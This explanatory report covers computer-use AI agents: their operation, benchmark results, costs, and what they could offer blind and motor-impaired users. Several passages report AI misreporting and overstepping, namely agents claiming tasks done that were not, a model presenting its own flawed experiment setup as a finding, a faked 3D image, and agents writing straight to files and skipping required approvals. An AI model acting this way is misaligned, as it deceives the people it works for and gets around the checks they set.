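# Autonomous computer-use agents: better access to computers and the automation of clerical work

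## What are computer-use agents, and what has been claimed for and against them?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a request by operating software step by step through its interface, as a person would. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls through programs and websites to achieve it, whereas a chatbot only returns text. In conventional office automation, a programmer links two programs through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues point out in *WorkArena++* (2024) that agents can also automate software without an API.

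Since 2024, researchers and developers have claimed that computer-use agents could make computers accessible to people with disabilities or little technical skill. They have also claimed that agents could do a large part of routine computer work, and that the effects on employment should therefore be studied before agents are deployed. These claims usually appear together, often in a single paragraph, but they need quite different evidence.

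### How an agent works

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to enter an emailed invoice in the firm's accounting program. The agent first observes the screen, typically by taking a screenshot, which shows the inbox. An AI model receives the request, the screenshot and a record of earlier steps, and returns one action, which is to click on the supplier's message. Ordinary software performs the click. The agent then takes a new screenshot, and the model returns the next action, which opens the attachment. The agent reads the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date, switches to the accounting program, opens a blank bill and fills in the fields, observing the screen again after each action. When the screen shows the saved bill, the model returns a stop action and a message for the bookkeeper.

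In *MolmoWeb* (2026), Gupta, Wolters and colleagues describe an agent for websites that follows this pattern closely. At each step, the model receives a screenshot, the address and title of the current page, and the last ten actions. It then writes a short sentence of reasoning and an action, giving any click as a position on the screen. The record of past actions matters because the invoice is out of view once the accounting program fills the screen, and an agent that has kept no note of the amount must go back for it.

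The loop also has a formal version. In *VisualWebArena* (2024), Koh, Lo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, from 910 tasks on a classified-ads site, a shop and a forum. They model the agent and its surroundings as a partially observable Markov decision process, written (S, A, Ω, T):

- S is the set of states. A state is everything that is true of the system at one moment, such as the page now open and every record in the accounting database.
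- A is the set of actions. *VisualWebArena* has twelve, among them click, type, scroll, go back and stop.
- Ω is the set of observations. Each one reveals only part of the state. A colleague may have entered the same invoice yesterday, and nothing on the blank form would show it.
- T is the transition function, T: S × A → S, which gives the next state from the current state and the action. In the benchmark the same click in the same state always has the same result. Live websites offer no such guarantee.

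A reward function, R: S × A → {0, 1}, then scores the attempt, returning 1 at the final step if the agent has achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. If the task is to order the cheapest red blanket in a certain category, the scoring program opens the latest order and checks for the right product code and the word "Red". There is no partial credit, so an invoice with the correct supplier and amount but the wrong due date would score 0.

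The reward depends on a check that researchers wrote for each task in advance, not on whether the agent reports success. In an office nobody has written such a check, so the bookkeeper has only the agent's closing message unless someone opens the bill to check. A silent failure occurs when an agent reports a task as done but has left it undone or done it wrong.

### Screen readers and the accessibility tree

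Koh and colleagues list four ways an agent can observe a web page. In the page's code, the "Save" button on the bookkeeper's form is a tag inside layers of layout instructions. In the accessibility tree, it is a short entry with a role ("button") and a name ("Save"). In a screenshot, it is only a coloured rectangle with lettering. The fourth way is a screenshot on which a small program has drawn a numbered box around everything clickable, so the model can answer "click 14" instead of working out a position.

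The accessibility tree was originally made for screen readers, not AI. Many blind people use a computer through a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of a screen, or sends them to a braille display, one element at a time. A screen reader can't work from a picture of a button. It needs data that identifies the rectangle as a button and gives its name. Browsers and operating systems therefore supply the accessibility tree, a structured list of the controls in a page or program, with their names and roles. Screen readers are one kind of assistive technology, the hardware and software that let a disabled person use a computer. Other kinds include magnifiers, switches and voice control.

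Agent builders found the accessibility tree convenient because it is text, which language models handle well, and is shorter than the page's code. Boisvert and colleagues describe it as a compressed form of that code. In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), Li, Bishop and colleagues at Google built an agent for Android phones that read the tree instead of looking at the screen. Each entry gave an element's type, text, position and status, such as whether a box was ticked. Screens in their data averaged about 200 elements, so they dropped those without a text description, except switches and text fields.

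A structure made for disabled users thus became an input for agents, so its gaps affect them too. If a developer leaves an icon button without a label, a blind user cannot tell what it does, and a filter like the one Li and colleagues used can remove the button from the agent's input. They expected popular apps, which tend to have well-labelled trees and friendlier interfaces, to be easier for agents, and a comparison of Google's apps with others supported this. An agent that relies on the tree is therefore likely to do worst in the software where a screen-reader user most needs help.

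Agents that work from screenshots avoid this dependence, at least while they run. Gupta and colleagues chose screenshots because people also work from what they see, because page code varies between sites and breaks with small updates, and because one page's accessibility tree can take up tens of thousands of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Agents that read the tree still produced most of the machine-made demonstrations in their training data, and the tree's names and roles, the kind of labels that screen readers depend on, supplied more than seven million examples of where to click.

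### The argument and its later versions

Like many AI papers, *VisualWebArena* (January 2024) closes with a short statement of broader impacts, which gives the standard argument about agents, access and work. Koh and colleagues wrote that strong agents could make computer tasks more accessible, "potentially aiding individuals with disabilities or those lacking technical skills", and might automate "large portions of routine computer work". They added that existing agents could not manage even simple tasks, but that this prospect showed a need to consider the effects on employment carefully "if/when" agents came into real use.

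The paper's experiments support the remark about weakness, since the best agent completed 16.4 per cent of the tasks and people completed 88.7 per cent. The experiments are not evidence for or against the two forecasts, because the human scores came from seven college students and the benchmark does not measure what disabled users can do with an agent or what employers would do with one.

Computer-use agents soon became available. In October 2024 Anthropic released a computer-use feature with its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents and blind users, lists Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini Spark alongside them.

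In June 2025, *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2024 paragraph word for word. The two papers have no author in common, but Liu and colleagues had tested a method on the earlier benchmark and copied its impact statement as well. The copy keeps "if/when", although Operator had been released five months earlier. It also keeps the description of agents as too weak for simple tasks "as shown in this paper", although the method roughly doubled the 2024 success rate. The repetition suggests that the paragraph had become a formality, and it adds no independent support for the argument.

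Three of the original authors, Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, revised this statement in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026). They no longer describe agents as incapable, and they report that several models now score above people on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They hope agents will help users who have difficulty with complex software, and do not mention disability or technical skill. They are more specific about the work at stake, which includes data entry, document editing and software configuration. The 2024 sentence said that careful consideration was needed but not who should give it. They now ask developers to consider human oversight, the costs to workers of changing jobs, and designs that "complement rather than simply replace human labor". They also call for tests across diverse users before deployment, and do not intend their own system, in its present form, for live accounts.

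Other papers often discuss access or jobs but not both. The ethics section by Li and colleagues promises visually impaired users access to a much wider range of apps and does not mention employment. The impact statement of *AssistantBench* (2024), a benchmark of time-consuming web tasks, warns of effects on the job market but does not claim any benefit for disabled users. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), which measures how efficiently agents work, presents automation as a gain for workers, who would have more time for creative or strategic tasks. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (November 2026) counts agents among assistive technologies, which takes the benefit to disabled people for granted. It lists security, coordinated fake campaigns and harmful errors as risks but does not mention jobs.

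### What would have to be true

The access claim is that computer-use agents would help people with disabilities or limited technical skill to use computers. A single satisfied user could support that claim, so a better test is whether agents let people finish tasks that they could not finish, or could finish only slowly, with the tools they already have. For agents to pass this test, the interface has to be the main obstacle, since an agent cannot help someone who has no computer or connection. The agent must also be able to use badly labelled software. Finally, the user must be able to check the result, and a blind bookkeeper who cannot read an unlabelled form will not be able to read what the agent has typed into it.

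Disability and lack of skill, which the 2024 sentence puts side by side, are different problems. A blind accountant may know exactly what to ask for and be held up only by missing labels. A beginner with good eyesight can see every button and still not know what the program can do, or which warning to take seriously. Gupta and colleagues list disability, inaccessible design and limited digital skills as separate barriers. As late as September 2026, *Are We There Yet?* described the reliability of current agents for blind users as unclear.

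The automation claim is that agents could do a large part of routine computer work. A routine task is one that a person can do by following explicit rules, whether or not anyone has written them down. In an example from Boisvert and colleagues, the agent must delete duplicate entries from a list of expenses. In the easier version, the request spells out the steps. In the harder one, the agent gets a ticket, as an employee would, and has to find the company's expense rules in an internal handbook. The claim holds only if routine tasks make up a large share of computer work and agents do them well enough that running, checking and correcting the agents costs less than doing the work by hand.

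Even then, the effect on jobs does not follow directly, and the sources disagree about it. In *WorkArena* (2024), Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, who tested agents on ServiceNow's office platform, expected roles to evolve more often than disappear. They cited the translation industry, which was still thriving after machine translation had disrupted it. That is only one industry, and their source dates from 2021, before the current language models. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that where firms use agents instead of employees, people lose work, and the gap widens between those who build the technology and those whose data went into it, often without their consent. Which view is right depends on what employers do with the hours they save and how much more work customers order once it is cheaper, and benchmark scores cannot settle either question.

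The access and automation claims also conflict. Drouin and colleagues hoped that agents would open jobs to people whose disabilities, such as visual impairments, had kept them out of certain roles. Boisvert and colleagues express the same hope but, a few lines later, warn of displacement, the loss of paid work to machines. Both groups were writing about office work on a computer. An agent that can enter an invoice for a blind bookkeeper can also enter it without a bookkeeper, so agents could eliminate the same jobs they make accessible.

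The assessment claim is a demand that someone examine the effects on employment and society before agents are deployed. It makes sense only if some method can reveal something about those effects in advance, and if whoever applies it can still delay or change a release. Drouin and colleagues suggested that benchmarks might help by indicating which roles automation is likely to affect, so that workers could retrain early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) makes a similar case for a benchmark of large repetitive workloads, on which agents try to replace repeated calls to an expensive AI model with a cheap program. It argues that as these programs approach the quality of the best models, workers, employers and policymakers get earlier warning of displacement. Such a benchmark can show when a kind of task is becoming cheap to automate, but estimating the number of jobs at risk would also require knowing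 how many people are paid to do the task and what else their jobs involve.

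## How much routine computer work can agents do on their own?

By mid-2026, the best computer-use agents were completing short desktop tasks more often than people did on the same benchmark. The best agent finished about one in five workflows that typically take a person an hour or two. Models released since then do better, but long tasks remain much harder for agents than short ones.

### Short tasks

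The best agent of early 2024 completed about a sixth of the tasks in VisualWebArena, far fewer than people did. OSWorld, from the same year, tests agents on a full desktop with office programs, email, an image editor and a browser, rather than only on websites. A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. Few tasks involve more than one or two programs.

People complete about 72 per cent of the OSWorld tasks. In a table that R&D World (2026) published in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.7 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.4 and 85.0 per cent. The agents took a corrected version of the test, OSWorld-Verified, so the comparison with people is approximate.

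Scores like these make computer use look largely solved, and OpenAI has sold its models on that basis. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, calls the model the world's best for computer use and offers it for tedious jobs such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) that the company presented the model as the start of an era in which users need never click or type unless they want to.

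The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators reached the opposite conclusion in *OSWORLD 2.0* (June 2026), finding agents "still far from professional-level computer use". The disagreement is mostly about which tasks to count. Some of the models they tested had scored around 80 per cent on the original OSWorld, but the new tasks were about 48 times as long as the original ones.

### OSWorld 2.0

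The new benchmark consists of 108 workflows, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It starts with the company's reimbursement guidelines open and has to find the account codes and upload rules in them. It then fills in the claim on an outdated portal, taking the amounts from messy receipts and matching them with emails and bank charges. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email arrives and changes what it should do. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the employee about before submitting.

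To make such tasks repeatable, the researchers built 31 websites, including imitations of an email service, a bank and a team chat. An AI model plays the user and answers the agent's questions using a limited set of facts. When the agent stops, scoring software compares the final state of the files and websites with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. A workflow counts as complete only if the agent earns full marks. Otherwise, the agent gets partial credit.

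With a limit of 500 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 per cent of the workflows and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0 per cent. Three cheaper models from Chinese companies each completed less than 5 per cent. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 49.5 per cent, so the leading agents typically did about half of what a task required. An expense claim with the right total and the wrong account code might earn most of the credit even though a finance department would reject it.

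The 20.6 per cent is not an estimate of how much office work agents can do. Trained annotators wrote about 90 per cent of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own jobs, and looked for features that earlier benchmarks had neglected. Research, education and creative production make up over 40 per cent of the set, which also includes video editing and engineering drawings. None of the requests came from blind or inexperienced users, whose results may differ.

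Newer models score higher on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 70.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7 per cent for its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores include partial credit and cover only a subset of tasks that run without an internet connection, so they are not comparable to the 20.6 per cent completion rate. They are more comparable to the 54.8 per cent partial-credit score, but an agent with that score finished only about one in five workflows. GPT-6 Astra probably finished many more, but its partial-credit score doesn't show how many.

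That comparison predates Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises as better at computer use. Another benchmark, AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, gives some idea of the pace of improvement. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5 scores 17.4 per cent, Fable 5.1 31.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 41.4 per cent. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9 per cent, according to Anthropic figures relayed in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026). The best of these models scores about three times as high as Fable 5, a leading model in June, but still fails nearly half of the test.

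### How agents fail on long tasks

Agents on OSWorld 2.0 seldom had trouble operating programs, but they lost track of the task as a whole. In one workflow, the agent processes purchase orders while instructions keep arriving by team chat. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers again. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. In a real office, either mistake could go unnoticed until someone reconciled the accounts.

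Agents also guessed when they should have asked. When applying for a visa document, the weaker agents submitted the form without the required financial evidence, although they could have asked the simulated user questions. On the expense claim, an agent read the account codes, checked the bank charges and submitted a claim that could still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents. If the agent then reports the claim as filed, the result is a silent failure. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7 per cent of the agents' activity.

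Some tasks are hard for agents for reasons that have little to do with length. For example, when an advertisement drifts across a travel-booking page, a person closes it without thinking, but an agent works from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Among workflows that a skilled person finishes in under half an hour, only 11 per cent were easy for the agents and 44 per cent were hard.

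Agents still complete far fewer long workflows than short ones. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 per cent of the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10 per cent of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer.

### Errors over many steps

Long tasks are demanding because each step adds a chance of failure. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of finishing a task of *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it took one action at a time.

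| Reliability per step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 61% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 73% |

An agent that completes each step correctly 99.5 per cent of the time would finish 86 per cent of 30-step tasks and 20 per cent of 318-step tasks. Those figures are close to the best scores on OSWorld and on OSWorld 2.0 at its launch, so task length alone could explain the gap between the two benchmarks. To finish 90 per cent of the 318-step tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.97 per cent of steps right, or make one error in roughly 3,000 steps.

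The close match is partly luck, because real agents break both assumptions. Agents can recover from many errors, such as opening the wrong menu, which makes their chances better than the formula implies. Errors are also not independent, because one mistake can cause others. If the agent misreads the reimbursement rules at the start, every line of the claim may be wrong, and information lost by step 50 is still missing at step 250.

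The published results show that the formula is of little use for judging any one agent. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9 per cent of the tasks in its 318 steps, which implies 99.4 per cent reliability per step. Under the same one-action rule, Opus 4.8 completed 18.5 per cent in about 190 steps, which implies 99.1 per cent. The better agent looks less reliable because it got more done with each step. Better planning can therefore raise the completion rate even if the error rate per step stays the same.

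Catching errors early also helps. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), by Ma, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba, divides the work between three copies of a model. A manager sets one small task at a time, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. The auditor sees the executor's report but not its reasoning, and the manager treats nothing as done until the auditor has confirmed it. This raised Opus 4.7's score from 20.0 to 34.3 per cent on a subset of 34 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, a gain of about five tasks. On the full benchmark, the weaker Qwen 3.7-Plus went from 2.8 to 8.3 per cent. Many failures were evidently recoverable, but the agents had not checked their work. Even with the auditor, Opus 4.7 left about two-thirds of its tasks unfinished.

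### Complete jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests even longer work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects done by freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's result on each project with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of the agent's results that they judge acceptable.

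When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The mid-2026 update, described in *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, put GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and Fable 5 at 16.1 per cent. Part of the gain came from the software around the model, in which a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. In November, according to Anthropic figures reported by Vonk, the rate rose from 17.9 per cent with Fable 5.1 to 41.3 per cent with Fable 5.2, two months later.

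Little of this work is clerical. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animation and audio, as well as data analysis, so the index doesn't measure what share of invoicing or scheduling an agent could do. It does show agents improving quickly at whole jobs, which a client accepts or rejects as delivered. In programming, agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but according to 新智元 this pattern did not hold for these projects, which suggests that length is not the only thing that makes a task hard for agents.

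Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

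One failure shows why someone has to check the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word allowance so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models, and a reader of the finished report would have had no reason to suspect the setup. The models Epoch tested did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. This is somewhat encouraging for the automation claim, because clerical tasks often come with rules. Epoch dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

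In November, Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

### Errors in scoring

A benchmark score is only as reliable as the program that checks the agent's work, which can be too lenient or too strict. In an example from *OSWORLD 2.0*, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but a program that checks only the places along the way would give full credit for a driving route. A program that is too strict can reject a correct document over a harmless difference in formatting. To find both kinds of error before release, two people worked through each task by hand and several agents then attempted it, which exposed shortcuts and valid solutions that the designers had not expected.

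GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface on about a third of the tasks, and on about 14 per cent they extracted data that the program does not show its users. Such shortcuts are sometimes just efficient, but a company may use the on-screen form to enforce a rule, such as a required approval, and an agent that writes directly to the underlying file can skip it. A score based on the final state may not show whether the agent did so.

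AI graders can also overstate how well agents perform. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators on its Remote Labor Index with AI models, using automatic grading it had tuned on older agents. On newer agents, this grading gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, though it ranked the agents roughly correctly. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of the finished object, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that the shape was wrong. OSWorld 2.0 relies less on AI judgement, which accounts for about 12 per cent of its total score.

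Scores can also differ because companies run different versions of a test. OpenAI notes that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0 when it released Fable 5.1. OpenAI's own table uses the official settings for Claude models. Small differences between companies' figures therefore mean little, but the jump on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is far too large to explain this way.

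### What agent work costs

Developers pay for these models by the token, but the price per token is a poor guide to the price of a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. On a coding benchmark, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model cost $6.72 per task at one effort setting and $44.70 at the highest, where it scored lower than at the setting just below. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but it cost $12.82 per task to match the score Fable 5.2 achieved for $6.72.

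*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives an average of $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task on the company's general index, which works out to a rough rate of $36 per hour of running time. This rate is for the most expensive setting on tasks that mostly test reasoning, and it does not measure how much work an agent finishes in an hour. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, less than half the median time for a person on the full set.

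For an employer, the useful comparison is the cost of a finished task. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour, a round number chosen only for the arithmetic. A workflow of 1.6 hours then costs $48 by hand. If an agent tries first, the employer pays for the attempt and for someone to check it, and pays the clerk the full $48 whenever the agent has failed. The agent saves money only if

cost of attempt + cost of check < completion rate × $48.

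Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 per cent of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows, so the attempt and the check together would have to cost less than $9.89 to save money. The attempt alone cost about $72. For GPT-5.5, the limit was $6.24 and an attempt cost about $25.50. MiniMax M3, one of the cheap Chinese models, came closest to breaking even, at $2.40 against a limit of $2.21, but an employer would have to check and redo 95 of every 100 tasks. These estimates are rough because they combine average costs with a median time and give no value to half-finished work. A clerk might complete some of that work quickly if it were clear which parts were right.

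At a completion rate of 80 per cent, the limit would rise to $38.40. An agent that cost about $34 per attempt, as Opus 4.7 does, would then leave nearly $5 for checking, or roughly ten minutes of the clerk's time. For a two-minute task, the clerk's labour is worth only a dollar, so an agent that succeeds 85 per cent of the time has to cost less than 85 cents, including the check. That would pay for only 1.7 minutes of the clerk's time. Short tasks may therefore be worth delegating only in large batches, with spot checks or automatic checks.

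For freelance projects, a higher success rate can quickly change whether an agent costs less than a professional. Hiring professionals for the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index cost just over $144,000, or about $600 each on average. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and succeeded on 16.1 per cent, so each accepted project cost at most about $930. At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3 per cent, the same budget would come to about $360 per accepted project, not counting the cost of checking which work to accept.

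## What keeps people from using computers, and what could an agent change?

An agent that fails too often to replace a clerk might still help someone who cannot do the task, or who needs twice as long as other people. How much it helps depends on which step is difficult for that person. A blind user may spend most of their time finding the right button, a user with a tremor may spend it moving the pointer onto the button, and a beginner may not know that the button exists. An agent can find and press the button for any of them, but they still have to make a request and judge the result.

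### Blindness and low vision

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much longer everyday computer work takes without full sight. The researchers recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 tasks on Windows laptops, such as adding a 10-inch frying pan to an online shopping basket, moving a photo to the desktop and making a chart in Excel. They checked beforehand that a person could do every task with the keyboard alone.

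The sighted participants completed 99 per cent of the tasks and took 92 seconds on average. The blind and low-vision participants completed about 85 per cent and took 211 seconds, 2.28 times as long. Inexperience does not explain the difference, because they had used computers for almost 19 years on average and screen readers for 14. The setup may explain a little of it, because all eight blind and low-vision participants worked over a remote connection, while most of the sighted participants sat at the laptop. Two of the eight also found that their custom shortcuts did not work. The researchers ended each task after about eight minutes, so some people may have failed only because they ran out of time.

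One task shows why using a computer takes longer with a screen reader. Participants had to open a video in Media Player and play it at 1.5 times normal speed. A sighted person can look for the speed setting and click it. A blind person using a screen reader presses Tab or an arrow key, listens to the name of a control, and repeats this until they reach the right one. If the setting is inside a menu, they have to search through that too. After choosing a speed, they have to listen again to check whether it changed.

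The blind and low-vision participants averaged 179 key presses per task and never used the mouse. About 72 per cent of the presses were Tab or arrow keys, used mostly to move around the screen. Sighted participants averaged 73 actions per task, counting both mouse and keyboard. Both groups worked at nearly the same rate, about 0.8 actions per second, so the blind and low-vision participants took longer mainly because they needed more actions. An agent could remove the roughly 130 navigation presses per task, leaving about 50, fewer than the sighted participants' total.

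The saving would vary widely between people. One blind participant used 448 actions to format a Word document and another used only 39, because they had learned different ways of working. The saving would also vary with the task. In tasks that involved several programs, the group's success rate fell to 66 per cent. Switching programs often moved the screen reader's focus, and participants had to work out where they were before they could continue. None of the eight blind participants managed to record a chosen part of the screen, because they did not know the keyboard shortcuts it required, while all eight sighted participants did it by dragging the mouse.

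### Sharing control with an agent

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues then gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, under three conditions. In the normal condition, the agent had a mouse, a keyboard and a view of the whole screen. In the keyboard-only condition, it had no mouse, and a screen reader ran in the background. In the magnified condition, it had both the mouse and the keyboard but saw the screen at 150 per cent, so part of the desktop was always out of view.

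| | Tasks completed | Average time | Mouse and keyboard actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted participants | 99% | 92 s | 73 |
| Blind and low-vision participants | 85% | 211 s | 179 |
| Agent, normal | 78.3% | 325 s | 105 |
| Agent, keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 s | 211 |
| Agent, magnified screen | 28.3% | 1,072 s | 306 |

Even in its normal condition, the agent was slower and less successful than the blind participants. An experienced screen-reader user who handed over a typical task would have saved effort, but not time. The attempts also cost about $17 each, averaged over the three conditions, which is expensive for tasks such as changing the speed of a video. Newer models score well above Sonnet 4.5's 62.9 per cent on OSWorld and would probably complete more of these tasks, but we cannot tell from those scores whether they would do better with only a keyboard or a magnified screen.

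The keyboard-only result of 41.7 per cent shows how much this agent depended on a mouse, not how well an agent performs with a screen reader. The agent still saw the whole screen, and it received neither the screen reader's speech nor the accessibility tree. When a dialog box opened, it often kept sending commands to the wrong window, a mistake that the spoken output might have helped it avoid. Under magnification, the control it needed was often just out of view, and the agent could not work out which way to move. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL, completed 20 per cent of the tasks under normal conditions and none in the other two conditions. On the magnified screen, it gave click positions that were correct only for the full-sized one.

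These limits matter when a person and an agent share control. Suppose a blind bookkeeper asks an agent to open a bill and fill in the supplier, then takes over to enter the amount. If the agent used a mouse, the bookkeeper may have heard little of what it did and may have to search for where it stopped. An agent that used the keyboard could leave the focus on the amount field, and the bookkeeper could learn and repeat its steps. Someone with low vision has a similar problem if the agent works outside the enlarged part of the screen.

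The blind and low-vision participants said they wanted this kind of shared work, with an agent that adds to their own ways of using a computer instead of replacing them. They preferred an agent that suggests a next step or a shortcut, takes over routine parts of a task when asked, makes its actions easy to undo, and describes what it is doing in language that suits a screen reader.

If the person delegates the whole task, the agent's way of working matters much less. It can click on a full-sized image of the screen, perhaps on another computer, while the person does something else, so the relevant result is 78.3 per cent and there is no reason to take away the agent's mouse. But the person still has to find out whether the task is done. In all three conditions, the agent often completed every step except the last, for example by changing a setting without clicking "Apply". The blind participants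 seldom made this mistake, because they waited to hear a confirmation such as "Saved" and often repeated an action to make sure. A person who delegates loses those checks unless the agent reports them reliably.

### Inaccessible websites

All the tasks in A11y-CUA could be done with a keyboard, but many websites create further obstacles. Every year, the accessibility organisation WebAIM uses software to check the home pages of the million most popular websites. According to its *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, the software detected an average of 56.1 accessibility errors per page in 2026, up from 51 in 2025.

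Almost every site has some accessibility errors. A table of yearly results published by the web designer Ott shows that 95.9 per cent of home pages in 2026 failed at least one check against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, compared with 94.8 per cent in 2025 and 97.8 per cent in 2019. The rate therefore fell by less than two percentage points in seven years. The true rate is higher, because automated checks cannot detect every kind of error. But an error can be anything from faint text to a payment button without a name, so these figures do not show how many sites disabled people cannot use.

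Pages have also grown. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* gives an average of 1,437 elements per home page, 22.5 per cent more than a year earlier. The number of errors rose by only 10 per cent, so the share of elements with an error fell slightly, from about 4.1 to 3.9 per cent. But someone using a screen reader still meets more errors per page and may have more elements to get through.

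Whether an agent can get past an error depends on the kind of error and on how the agent reads the page. The most common kind is text with too little contrast, which mainly affects people with low vision. It appeared on 83.9 per cent of home pages in the February 2026 scan, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026). An agent can often read such text from a screenshot or the page's code and present it in a form that suits the user.

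Missing names are harder to deal with. In the previous year's survey, WebAIM (2025) found form fields without proper labels on 48.2 per cent of home pages, empty links on 45.4 per cent and empty buttons on 29.6 per cent. Missing names also hinder an agent that reads the accessibility tree, but one that uses screenshots can often identify a field from the words beside it, or a search button from its magnifying-glass icon. Such an agent could make some sites usable without any work by their owners, although it may have to guess what an unusual icon does.

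Shopping sites averaged 71.2 accessibility errors per home page in 2025 and government sites 37.2, so agents may have more barriers to remove in shopping than in public services. But these figures cover only home pages. Clerical work takes place mostly in accounting programs, internal portals and other software behind a login, where error rates could be quite different.

### Motor impairment

People with tremor, weakness, paralysis or pain may see the right button at once but have difficulty pressing it. In a comment on *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, a volunteer who refurbishes computers for disabled people describes users who need 10 to 15 seconds to position the pointer and click. The volunteer argues that the cookie notice on almost every new website is a barrier for these users.

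The sighted participants in A11y-CUA averaged 19 clicks and 92 seconds per task. At 10 to 15 seconds per click, a figure that comes from one person's account, the clicks alone would take three to five minutes. An agent could make nearly all of them. This could also help people who click fairly quickly, because fatigue and pain may build up with each movement and limit how long they can work in a day.

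Better measurements are scarce. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues point to an earlier dataset of more than 700 people of different ages and motor abilities, but it covers only pointing, dragging and similar movements. Researchers can use it to measure how much slower a single movement is, but not how many complete tasks an agent would make possible.

Many people with motor impairments avoid using a pointer at all. With voice control, a user can say "click Save" if the software has a name for the button. If it doesn't, the user can usually ask for numbers to appear over the controls and say one, much as some agents choose from numbered boxes on a screenshot. An agent would let the user state the goal in one sentence instead of naming each control. This would help less if the software has trouble recognising the user's speech.

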